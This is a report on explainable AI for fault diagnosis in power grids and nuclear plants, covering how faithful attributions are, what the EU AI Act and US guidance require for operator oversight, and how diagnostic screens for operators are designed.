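In one of the flagged images, the classifier correctly reported flashover damage on a shell, but the heat map highlighted the shell's printed ID tag, and glare almost hid the damage. The prediction would still count as correct in an accuracy score. The researchers call a feature like this a non-causal shortcut, because the tag has nothing to do with the damage.

The detector flagged 11% to 19% of images on average, depending on the classifier and fault class. Between 48% and 64% of the flagged images were misclassified, and the detector caught 24% to 44% of all misclassifications. If experts corrected every flagged error, accuracy across all images would rise by 6 to 10 percentage points. The results varied widely because the test sets were small, including one of 49 images.

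Floreale and colleagues compared their detector with a faithfulness score. To calculate the score, they masked random parts of each image 10,000 times and checked whether the output changed most when the masks covered highlighted areas. Their detector had a slightly better balance of caught errors and false flags in all four comparisons, but the differences were small relative to the variation. The faithfulness score is also an odd way to look for misclassified images, since an explanation can be faithful to a wrong diagnosis.

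The method learns what is normal from correctly classified images, so it would treat heat maps that highlight ID tags as normal if the classifier had often used the tags and still got the right answer. The researchers also built detectors only for images that the classifier had labelled as broken or flashover. One classifier gave 26% of flashover shells another label, and any it labelled healthy would never reach a reviewer. The detector accepted one misclassified healthy shell because the classifier had focused on a stain that looked like flashover damage.

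### Graph explanations compared with random guesses

In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Power Grid Fault Detection*, Bosso, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a model that locates short circuits from voltages across a grid. They simulated 26,820 faults on a grid with 34 stations, 38,450 on one with 123, and 31,200 on a low-voltage city network with 390. They had seven explanation methods each select the ten most important connections, then compared these selections with random ones.

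They used two measures. Fidelity+ is the share of cases in which the diagnosis changes after the highlighted part is removed, so a high value means that the part was necessary. Fidelity− is the share in which the diagnosis changes when only the highlighted part remains, so a low value means that the part was sufficient. The characterisation score combines them:

score = 1 / [ 0.5 / Fidelity+ + 0.5 / (1 − Fidelity−) ]

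If Fidelity+ is 0.8 and Fidelity− is 0.6, the score is 0.53. This is lower than the simple average of 0.8 and 0.4 (1 − Fidelity−), because the formula lowers the score of an explanation that does well on only one measure.

On the smallest grid, most gradient-based methods did no better than random selection. The exception was Integrated Gradients, which gave the best results on the 34-station and 123-station grids. Two methods that alter the input and observe the output were good at finding sufficient parts of the smallest grid but had the lowest Fidelity+. An engineer could not have told a good method from one close to guessing by looking at a neat diagram with ten red lines.

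Scores were generally lower on the two larger grids. Bosso and colleagues attribute this to the grids' complexity, but the fixed limit of ten connections may also have contributed, since ten is a much larger share of the connections in a small grid.

The measures are imperfect. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tested Fidelity+ on graphs with known correct explanations. In one experiment, the score was highest when half of the correct connections were missing. The random baseline is therefore valuable, because it shows the score a worthless explanation would receive under the same conditions.

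Engineers can also compare explanations with a known answer. *PowerGraph* (2024) provides simulated cascading failures, in which one outage leads to others, and marks the lines that failed during each cascade. If an explanation highlights other lines, it may be wrong about the model, or it may correctly describe a model that relies on the wrong lines. Engineers have to test faithfulness separately to find out which.

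### When a language model writes the explanation

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, July 2026) describes a system that writes explanations for people without technical training. A neural network detects faults from three currents and three voltages. It was trained and tested on 12,001 records and was right in 99% of test cases. A language model then receives the diagnosis, the most important inputs, the direction of their influence and two quality scores, and writes five short points about them.

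Readers can use the additive property to check a misclassified case in the study. The baseline output was 0.445, where 0 means no fault and 1 means a fault. The contributions were as follows:

| Input | Misclassified case | Correctly classified case |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage C | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Voltage B | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Current B | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Current A | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Current C | −0.07 | −0.03 |
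| Voltage A | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Baseline plus contributions | −0.005 | −0.005 |

Both totals are zero within rounding, so the model reported no fault in both cases. One of these answers was wrong, so that case must have been a missed fault. Five of its six contributions pushed the output away from a fault, although Nanduri and colleagues write that the contributions seemed to point to one. The contributions account for the whole output, contrary to the paper's suggestion that the attributions may not have fully captured the model's decision. The model was confident and wrong, and the totals don't distinguish this case from the correct one.

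The researchers, not the language model, made this interpretation, but it shows how easily a fluent explanation can contradict the numbers beside it. The study did not test whether the generated text matched the attributions or helped readers.

The quality scores don't show whether an explanation is true. The study reports a fidelity of 1.00 and concludes that the explanations are faithful, but this score only measures whether the baseline and contributions add up to the output. Swapping the contributions of voltage C and current C in the misclassified case wouldn't change the total, so fidelity would still be 1.00 even though the explanation would identify the wrong sensor. The stability score of 0.998 shows that the attributions barely change under small disturbances, but attributions that are consistently wrong would also be stable.

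A utility can use a program to compare each generated statement about the direction of an input's effect, or its rank, with the attributions and reject text that disagrees. Reviewers can also give the language model deliberately altered attributions and see whether the text changes to match. If the model still gives the textbook account of a short circuit, it is writing from general knowledge and not from the case.

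### Correct labels from bad reasoning

*Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* (Li and Groth, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge how a model reaches its diagnosis as well as whether the label is right. A model can give the correct label by using a shortcut in the data instead of following how the fault spreads. It can also name an abnormal condition correctly but confuse a symptom with its cause, and an operator who acts on the symptom may leave the original fault in place.

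They apply this argument to graph models in particular, because whoever builds the graph decides which parts of the system can exchange information. They list seven kinds of graph, which support different claims.

| Kind of graph | What a link represents | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Statistical correlation between signals | The correlation may be spurious |
| Process interaction | Dependence between parts during operation | Changes with operating conditions |
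| Topology | A physical connection | A connection does not guarantee causal influence |
| Propagation path | A route by which engineers expect a fault to spread | New faults may spread differently |
| Functional | A function's role in serving another function or a goal | Experts have to build it |
| Temporal causal | An immediate or delayed causal effect | Sensitive to assumptions and data quality |
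| Bayesian or risk assessment | A probabilistic dependence | Only as good as the prior model |

For example, a similarity graph may link two substations because their voltages dip together whenever a shared supply line fails. A highlighted link between them does not mean a fault travelled from one to the other. The graphs Bosso and colleagues used show physical connections, so their red lines mark parts of the grid that influenced the model, which may not be the path of the fault.

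Some studies claim more than their evidence supports. *Causality and Interpretability for Electrical Distribution System faults* (2025) presents graph attributions as clear insights into the possible causes of a fault and reports 99.44% accuracy. Accuracy measures how often the model's labels were right, so it cannot show that the highlighted inputs caused the fault.

It is reasonable to object to Li and Groth that a model with enough correct diagnoses needs no further justification, as long as service conditions match the test. But shortcuts can fail when conditions change. Kauffmann and colleagues found, for example, that new image-resizing software made their defect detector miss far more defects. Li and Groth's paper is a perspective with no experiment of its own, so it doesn't show how often fault diagnosis models rely on shortcuts.

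Li and Groth's standard for a valid explanation also combines too many criteria, since it requires the explanation to be faithful, physically meaningful and relevant to the operator. If a model relies on ID tags, a faithful explanation of it can't be physically meaningful. That explanation would fail their standard, although engineers need it to find the flaw in the model.

### Tying an explanation to physical flows

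Engineers can use functional models to check explanations against a plant's physics. Multilevel flow modelling describes a plant by its goals, the functions that serve them, and the flows of mass and energy between those functions. The model might represent a pipe as a transport function and a tank as a storage function. If an engineer sets one function to an abnormal state, the software computes which other functions the disturbance could reach.

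Shin and colleagues built such a model of their simulated nuclear plant, covering 30 systems and components. They trained a neural network on 425 scenarios of normal operation and 15 abnormal events, and it was right 99.98% of the time on new scenarios. They then used the functional model to filter the network's explanations in four steps:

1. The network diagnoses an event, such as a leak in the line that draws coolant out of the reactor circuit for treatment.
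2. The functional model starts from the corresponding disturbance, here a low flow in that line, and produces a tree of possible consequences.
3. The software takes the highest LRP relevance score in each component and adds these scores along every branch of the tree.
4. The display shows the components on the branch with the highest total and leaves out the rest.

In one test, a tube leaked in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor heats a separate water circuit. LRP gave high relevance to the steam generator, a low-pressure feedwater heater and the essential service water system. The filter removed the service water system, which lay outside the selected flow path, and added the pressuriser, which controls pressure in the reactor circuit. It kept the feedwater heater, although the usual procedure for this event does not list it. The researchers suggest that such unfamiliar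 but physically consistent signs could give operators new insights.

The filter makes the explanation more plausible and more consistent with the physics, but less faithful. According to LRP, the network relied on service water, and did so again in a test with a loss of condenser vacuum. That reliance might be a harmless correlation or a shortcut specific to the simulator. Operators may not need to see it during an event, but reviewers do, so the unfiltered explanation belongs in the validation record. The faithfulness test in which LRP scored 9.38 applies to the unfiltered explanation, not to the one on the operator's display.

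A wrong diagnosis creates a more serious problem. The functional model starts from the event the network names, so it would work out the consequences of the wrong event and keep only the components that fit. The operator would see a coherent physical explanation of an event that was not happening. The version of LRP that the researchers used also drops evidence against the diagnosis, and that evidence might have warned the operator.

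The same functional model could instead serve as a check. Software could calculate what share of the network's relevance falls outside the consequences of the diagnosed event, and compare it with the share for other events. If the share is large, or a different event fits better, the display could warn the operator rather than remove the mismatch. Shin and colleagues have not yet evaluated their display with users, and call for a usability evaluation to ensure it would work as a support system.

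## What laws and official guidance require of a diagnostic tool

A utility in the European Union may soon be legally required to ensure that operators can understand and overrule a diagnostic tool. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which will include some fault diagnosis tools. In the United States, most official documents about AI in infrastructure are advisory, although older binding rules still apply to the equipment.

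The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A utility that builds a tool for its own control room is probably both. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, asked the European Commission to confirm this.

### When a tool counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

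The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for purposes like performance optimisation, service efficiency or non-safety quality control do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't rule out this classification just by describing its product as an efficiency tool.

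The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May, two months before the new definition became law, so the final version may classify some systems differently. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

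The draft adds a condition that point 2 does not spell out. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the user must be a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same tool can therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another. Utilities do not have to tell suppliers whether they have been designated, but they can use their purchasing documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

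Point 2 does not list railways. AI in a train can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under EU rail law. The articles on transparency and human oversight are not among them, so the detailed requirements have to come from rail legislation.

### A relay, an adviser and a maintenance ranking

A learned model inside a protective relay is the easiest of the three to classify. The relay disconnects short circuits to prevent fires, injuries and wrecked equipment, and if it fails to trip, the danger continues. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, doesn't mention relays, but it includes a water-pressure sensor and a system that adjusts traffic lights. A relay protects people and equipment at least as directly as either, so at a designated utility it would almost certainly be high-risk.

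A tool that advises control-room operators is much harder to classify, because most such tools fit two of the Commission's examples, only one of which is high-risk. Both examples are systems that detect anomalies in grid data. The high-risk one supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, while the other detects anomalies "so that they are checked by the human operator".

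According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines state that a high-risk classification depends on the system's intended purpose and that human involvement does not rule it out. For diagnostic tools, the classification probably depends on how closely the output is tied to a critical decision. In the storm example, a tool that tells the operator whether the fault has cleared and the line can go back into service supports such a decision, so it is probably high-risk. A tool that groups the week's disturbances for an engineer to study is not.

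In another example, the European Commission excludes a system that warns the control room of an impending outage. It reasons that the warning is one precaution among several, and that a wrong warning would not itself cause an outage. This reasoning covers only false alarms, but operators who have come to rely on the system to warn them may overlook a fault it misses.

Under the new definition, a tool also qualifies if its failure endangers people. For a tool that advises operators, this depends partly on whether they would notice the fault without it. A utility can measure this by testing operators and the tool together. A provider that wants to classify its advisory tool as low-risk because "the operator always checks" should have evidence from such a test.

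A maintenance ranking usually falls outside the high-risk class. The Commission's examples exclude a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, because the pipeline's safety systems work independently of it. But McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft includes, among six safety functions, detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if left unaddressed. A ranking used to choose which transformers to inspect first, on top of a fixed inspection schedule, would probably stay outside the class. If the utility abolished the schedule and inspected only the transformers ranked highly, a miss could leave a dangerous defect in place, and there would be a stronger case for treating the tool as a safety component.

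DNV, a company that certifies industrial equipment, classified one of its products under the EU AI Act before the 2026 amendments. Agrell's *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application* describes how eight specialists in energy, AI, law and assurance assessed the product, a system that finds faults and weak spots in medium-voltage cables. They concluded that it was not high-risk, because DNV intends it as an advisory tool, but noted that the class of such a product depends on how customers use it. DNV was judging its own product, and its argument that the tool is only advisory would need to be reassessed under the new definition and the Commission's example of grid anomaly detection.

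People disagree about whether the class is too wide or too narrow. Eurelectric wants to limit it to systems that directly affect safety components and to exclude supportive algorithms. The Florence School of Regulation reports that stakeholders and researchers often find the definition too narrow, since it may exempt promising uses of AI such as managing electricity demand. For fault diagnosis, the uncertainty about whether the class covers tools that only give advice matters more than its width, because a supplier cannot tell from the examples what evidence it must produce.

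### Exemptions, and changes of use

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The part about deviations concerns patterns in people's decisions, so it does not cover detecting anomalies in voltages or pressures.

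McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to help infrastructure companies very little. A system that directly protects a grid or a water network does more than the minor supporting tasks the exemption describes. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

The provider classifies the system, supervised by national authorities, which consider the instructions, technical documentation and sales material together. Under the draft guidelines, forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material promotes them. The same applies to general-purpose systems, including language models, whose suppliers present them as suitable for almost anything.

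A utility can also turn a low-risk tool into a high-risk one. If it buys a cable-fault locator as an advisory product and then connects the output to a circuit breaker, it has changed the tool's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then provide documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn the tool into a high-risk system. A utility that may later automate a response should check for such a clause before buying.

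### What Articles 13 and 14 ask for

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect its performance or create risks. They must also describe the oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs, and any features that help explain its output.

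Article 13 does not require a particular kind of explanation, such as Shapley values or a heat map. A provider could comply by clearly stating the diagnosis, its uncertainty and the conditions in which the tool is unreliable. An attribution that fails the faithfulness tests would probably make compliance harder, since a misleading display does not help people interpret the output.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The provider must design it so that overseers are able to:

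- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The wording on automation bias is weak, because an operator can be fully aware of the bias and still accept a wrong diagnosis during a night shift.

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which matters for the relay because nobody can override a decision made in milliseconds. Oversight of a relay therefore has to mean that engineers approve its settings, can take the learned function out of service, keep conventional protection as a backup and investigate every operation afterwards. The operator can reject an individual diagnosis from the control-room adviser if there is time and other evidence to judge it by.

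Under Article 26, deployers must follow the system's instructions, monitor it, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is short for investigating a fault. NERC's misoperation standard gives an American owner about six months to find a cause and plan a correction, so a European utility working at the same pace could delete the logs just as its investigation ended.

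Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them, but it expressly excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. A household that loses power because an AI tool misread a fault can't use it to demand an explanation from the utility. The Act's requirement for understandable output therefore serves the utility's staff and the authorities, so engineers can design explanations for readers with technical training.

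### When the duties apply, and who checks

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, these requirements apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, rather than the original date of 2 August 2026. They apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Tools that enter service before the December 2027 date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining a model on new fault records might count as a significant change if it alters the tool enough. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to install tools early, and a utility that accepts an exempt tool will receive only the evidence its contract requires.

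Article 4 already applies to every AI system, whatever its class. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Since the amendments, it has required only that companies take measures to support that understanding, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An attendance list from a training course might satisfy Article 4, but it would be poor evidence of the competence that Article 26 will require of overseers.

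Before a system is used in critical infrastructure, its provider will assess it against the Act's requirements, without an independent certification body. The usual way to show compliance would be to follow harmonised standards, technical standards that carry a legal presumption of conformity. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published only one standard for high-risk AI so far, on quality management, and are still developing the others. Providers have no official figure for how much operator testing is enough to meet Article 14.

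### American guidance and the binding rules behind it

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. In this advisory document, the agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail.

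The guidance overlaps with Article 14. The agencies warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to work without it, and that false alarms and unexplained outputs add to an operator's workload. They want people to remain responsible for safety decisions and advise against giving those decisions to language models. The warning about lost skills goes further than Article 14 and matters for diagnosis, because an operator who can no longer read breaker alarms cannot usefully override a tool, even with a prominent override button.

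NERC's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (2024) discusses the use of such tools in grid control rooms. It is advisory, so NERC cannot enforce it.

NERC's reliability standards are binding and apply to equipment and staff whether or not AI is involved. If a relay that uses machine learning tripped wrongly, its owner would have to investigate under the same misoperation standard that covers other relays. Control rooms that run the transmission grid must employ certified system operators. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. These could include an AI tool whose advice operators rely on when they restore lines. None of these standards requires a check that operators can recognise a wrong diagnosis from a model.

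The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI, which covers 2023 to 2027, describes levels of autonomy from tools that assist human decisions to machines that decide alone. In 2024 the regulator and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, under which the scrutiny a system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. By that reasoning, the tool that Shin and colleagues tested on a simulated plant would face lighter scrutiny as an aid to operators than as part of a system that shuts down the reactor. Both documents are advisory, but a plant's licence and the safety regulations behind it are binding.

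### Can people do what the duties assume?

A law can require operators to oversee a diagnostic tool without ensuring that they can. An operator who sees only the tool's diagnosis and the waveform behind it may be unable to tell whether the diagnosis is right. Operators also have little time, and errors may be too rare for them to stay alert. If an operator then accepts a wrong diagnosis, the utility can point to its oversight procedure and blame the operator. The oversight requirement would then protect the utility more than the public, and the utility might even use it to justify putting a weak tool into service.

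This objection is convincing against oversight that exists only on paper. It does not show that the duty is useless, because a utility can measure how well its operators oversee the tool. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A provider and a utility could agree on the share of wrong diagnoses that operators must reject within the time available, then test whether they meet it. If operators reject all 60 wrong diagnoses in a trial, the rule of three supports the conclusion that they accept fewer than about 5% of wrong diagnoses, as long as the cases are independent and resemble real ones.

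A failed trial also helps a utility choose its safeguards. If operators accept 40% of the wrong diagnoses, the utility should not count human review as a safeguard. It could give operators evidence from a separate sensor, restrict the tool to faults they can verify, or keep using a conventional device for the dangerous cases.

But the Act sets no pass mark and does not expressly require a trial of operators and tool together. The provider has to make oversight possible and the deployer has to assign people to it, so both could comply without anyone measuring the result. Until standards add these requirements, a utility that wants a trial has to write it into its purchase contract.

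### From demands to evidence

The AI Act's requirements in the table apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, except for Article 4, which applies now to all AI systems.

| Demand | Source and force | Design or evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classification | AI Act, Article 6; binding | A written account of the tool's purpose, who acts on its output and what happens if it misses a fault |
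| Output that deployers can interpret | AI Act, Article 13; binding | A trial in which operators state what the tool has concluded and how certain it is, scored against its actual output |
| Stated accuracy and known limits | AI Act, Article 13; binding | Miss and false alarm rates with upper bounds for each fault type, and a list of faults and network conditions nobody has tested |
| Ability to notice malfunctions | AI Act, Article 14; binding | Warnings for missing or unusual inputs, tested with failed sensors and corrupted data |
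| Awareness of automation bias | AI Act, Article 14; binding | A joint test that includes wrong diagnoses and missed faults, with the share that operators accept |
| Power to override or stop | AI Act, Article 14; binding | A way to work without the tool, with timed drills; for a relay, conventional backup and a means of disabling the learned function |
| Competent overseers with authority | AI Act, Article 26; binding | Named staff, results from practical tests and a written rule that they may reject a diagnosis without prior approval |
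| Records of use | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26; binding | Logs of the input, output, model version and operator's decision, kept until the investigation ends |
| Staff understanding of AI | AI Act, Article 4; binding | Training on the particular tool's errors, with examples from the utility's own network |
| Retained skills and safe failure | CISA and partners; advisory | Regular diagnosis exercises with the tool switched off, and a tested fallback if it fails |
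| Investigation of wrong trips | NERC misoperation standard; binding | Enough stored data to reconstruct why a learned relay tripped or failed to trip |
| Scrutiny matched to autonomy and consequences | US nuclear regulator and partners; advisory | A stated level of autonomy, an analysis of the worst credible failure, and a new review before the tool gains more control |

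## Designing the screen on which an operator checks a diagnosis

The EU's AI Act will require that operators can interpret and override a high-risk tool's output, but it doesn't prescribe a screen layout. The right layout depends on what operators have to decide and how soon. After a line trips, a grid operator has minutes to decide whether to re-energise it. A nuclear plant operator has to find the right procedure before a worsening fault triggers an automatic shutdown. An operator planning tomorrow's power flows can wait an hour for a calculation to finish.

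Grid operators already have a lot to watch. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024) reports that an operator manages eight monitors on average, besides the wall displays, and that the data change every 4 to 10 seconds. It estimates that transmission operators in Texas receive 1,000 alarms on an average day but may have received more than 100,000 a day, or more than one per second, during the winter storm of 2021. A diagnostic tool gives operators even more to read, so its designers should know which step of the operator's reasoning each item on the screen supports.

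### Rasmussen's decision ladder

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen described those steps in a diagram called the decision ladder. An alert prompts the operator to look at the plant. The operator gathers readings, works out the plant's state, predicts what will happen next and weighs the options, then chooses a procedure and carries it out. The diagram separates what the operator knows at each stage from the mental work that leads to the next.

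Experienced operators often skip steps, and may go straight from the alert to the procedure when they have seen the same combination of alarms many times. Choi and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who found similar behaviour in firefighters. This shortcut is fast and usually works, but it can fail when an unusual event resembles a familiar one. A screen that shows only a diagnosis lets every operator take the same shortcut, including those without the experience to notice that something doesn't fit.

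### Seven kinds of information

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a diagnostic screen designed using the ladder. Nuclear plants have written procedures for abnormal events, and operators must choose the right one under time pressure. A late or wrong choice can turn a disturbance into an emergency. The module supports operators up to this choice, and separate software handles the response.

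| Information | Question it helps to answer | When the operator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Has something abnormal happened? | Always |
| Diagnostic result | Which abnormal state is most likely? | Always |
| Candidates with confidence | What else could it be? | On request |
| Reasons | Which systems and readings led to this result? | Details on request, though the screen has a panel for the systems |
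| Trip margin time | How long until the reactor shuts down automatically? | Classed as on request, but the screen has a panel for it |
| Entry conditions | Do the readings meet the procedure's written criteria? | Always |
| Signal validation | Are any sensors faulty? | Only if the software finds a fault, with details on request |

Before the operator opens the diagnostic display, a button lights up on the plant's main navigation bar. The display is a single screen, laid out from top to bottom and left to right. A yellow panel shows the most likely abnormal state and the procedure for it. Other panels show the time margin, a plant diagram that colours each system by its contribution to the diagnosis, and a true/false table of entry conditions. When the operator selects an item in any panel, its readings and trends appear in a shared panel on the same screen.

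Cho and Lee present a design but report no operator trial. They expect the layout to reduce mental effort and help operators make faster, more accurate judgements, and they plan to test it with operators on a plant simulator.

### A faulty sensor that looks like a plant fault

This invented example shows how the seven items work together. In a steam generator, heat from the reactor boils water, and pumps supply feedwater to replace it. The reading from one of the four water-level sensors starts to drift downwards, although the real level is normal. The faulty sensor feeds the alarm and the diagnostic model but does not control the feedwater valves.

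1. **Alert:** A low-level alarm sounds and the button for the diagnostic display lights up.
2. **Diagnostic result:** The yellow panel shows "loss of feedwater" and the number of the procedure.
3. **Trip margin time:** The software extrapolates the falling reading and estimates six minutes until shutdown.
4. **Reasons:** The feedwater system is red on the plant diagram, and the falling level is the main reading behind the diagnosis.
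5. **Candidates:** The operator opens the list and finds loss of feedwater at 78%, a feedwater leak at 15% and a valve fault at 7%.
6. **Entry conditions:** "Level below limit" is true, but "feedwater flow below steam flow" is false.
7. **Signal validation:** An entry appears for the level sensor, which disagrees with the other three.

The operator finds the error by selecting the signal validation entry, which shows one falling trend and three flat ones. The operator then rejects the diagnosis and sends a technician to the sensor. The mismatch in the entry conditions was a useful hint, but it could also have meant that a real fault was at an early stage. The first five items all repeat the error because they depend on the same bad reading. Even a faithful explanation would not help, because the model did respond to the falling level.

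The layout makes this error needlessly easy to miss. Operators reach the signal validation panel last, and the design shows sensor faults in grey, while the healthy feedwater system is red. An operator who sees an estimate of six minutes may also start the procedure before reaching that panel. Cho and Lee's own analysis lists misjudging a faulty sensor as an error of the first stage, monitoring and detection, which is a good reason to put the warning next to the diagnosis, for example "Loss of feedwater: level sensor suspect".

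An empty signal validation panel could mean that every sensor passed or that the check has stopped running. A line such as "four of four level sensors agree, checked five seconds ago" would remove the doubt, but it would not reveal a fault that affected all four sensors in the same way.

### One answer or several candidates

Showing a single diagnosis is quick to read and leads directly to a procedure. The drawback is anchoring, which *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes as over-reliance on the first piece of information a person sees. Showing several possible diagnoses reminds the operator that different faults can have similar symptoms. But a list takes longer to read, and the paper also warns that people tend to seek information that doesn't change what they do.

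Cho and Lee compromise by showing the top result and listing the other candidates on request. An operator anchored on the top result may never open the list. The software could open it automatically when the two leading candidates are close, say 48% and 41%, and require different procedures. If both require the same procedure, the operator doesn't need to choose between them during the event.

GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, shows operators several options from the start. It proposes plans to relieve forecast overloads on lines by changing how lines connect inside substations, but it does not classify faults. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations on part of the 110-kilovolt grid. Each plan specifies the connections for every time step of the next day.

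A table compares the plans with the default of leaving the substations in their normal arrangement. For each time step, it shows the highest line loading, both with all equipment working and after one component fails, and how much switching the plan needs. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning thresholds. Operators can then view the loading of individual lines and the exact switch positions. Relatively simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

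Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call this approach evaluative AI, because the tool provides evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They argue that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the evidence for this is thin. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested the tool with all eight of its users. Every operator completed the 11 tasks, four of them with some help, and average trust was 69 out of 100. The three operators who rated its usability gave it an average of 92 out of 100. But none of the test cases included poor advice from the tool, so the study does not show whether comparing plans helps operators notice a bad one.

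The developers also had to limit the number of new plans. Their method produces 20 to 30 plans a day, and operators need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. Calculating new plans also took too long. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist. It recalculates the plans' effects for each day but updates the list less often, for example once a month. This works because operators can use any plan that keeps the grid safe. A diagnostic tool can't leave out unfamiliar faults, because one of them may be the actual fault.

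### Should the operator answer first?

If operators commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's, they can't anchor on it. They also keep practising their diagnostic skills. Marot and colleagues consider loss of skill one of the most damaging risks of such tools in control rooms. The utility also gets a record of what operators would have concluded alone. But committing first takes time, and operators may then look only for evidence that supports their answer. An operator who hasn't noticed the fault also needs the tool to alert them first.

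A screen can partly meet both needs by separating detection from classification. It would raise the alert immediately but hide the type of fault until the operator has chosen an answer or "cannot tell". In the storm example, the operator could mark the fault as temporary or permanent in a few seconds. A compulsory question is harder to justify with six minutes until a reactor shutdown, so the software should then show its result at once.

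Koster's *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025) studies how interfaces could adapt to the urgency of a decision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that GridOptions let operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. The current version does not offer this.

### Which explanations to show without a request

Explanations that are always on screen help operators who are too busy to look for them, but they take up space and can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Explanations shown on request keep the screen clear, but operators may not ask for them when they feel sure, which is when seeing contradictory evidence would be most useful. A sensible rule is to keep the evidence that could disprove the diagnosis in view and put the supporting detail one click away. In the feedwater example, the disagreement between sensors and the unmet entry condition would always be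 visible, while the full list of contributions would open on a click.

VIPER, a maintenance tool from Idaho National Laboratory, diagnoses problems in the pumps and other equipment that supply cooling water to nuclear plants. Its displays include evidence that can disprove a diagnosis. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a plot that compares a current reading with its historical range. Another view connects trends with the operating log, so an operator can check whether a sudden change occurred because someone switched off a pump, which a list of influential sensors would not reveal.

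Operators will use explanations less as they learn the system. In TenneT's evaluation, they sometimes skipped the drawings of substation switches because they already knew which switches the plan would change. Requiring operators to click through every explanation would waste their time, and they would probably start clicking without reading.

### An explicit "unknown"

Many classifiers divide 100% of their confidence among the faults they have learned, so they can label a new kind of fault as a familiar one with high confidence. Cho and Lee acknowledge that models may behave unpredictably outside their training data, but they do not include "unknown" among their seven kinds of information.

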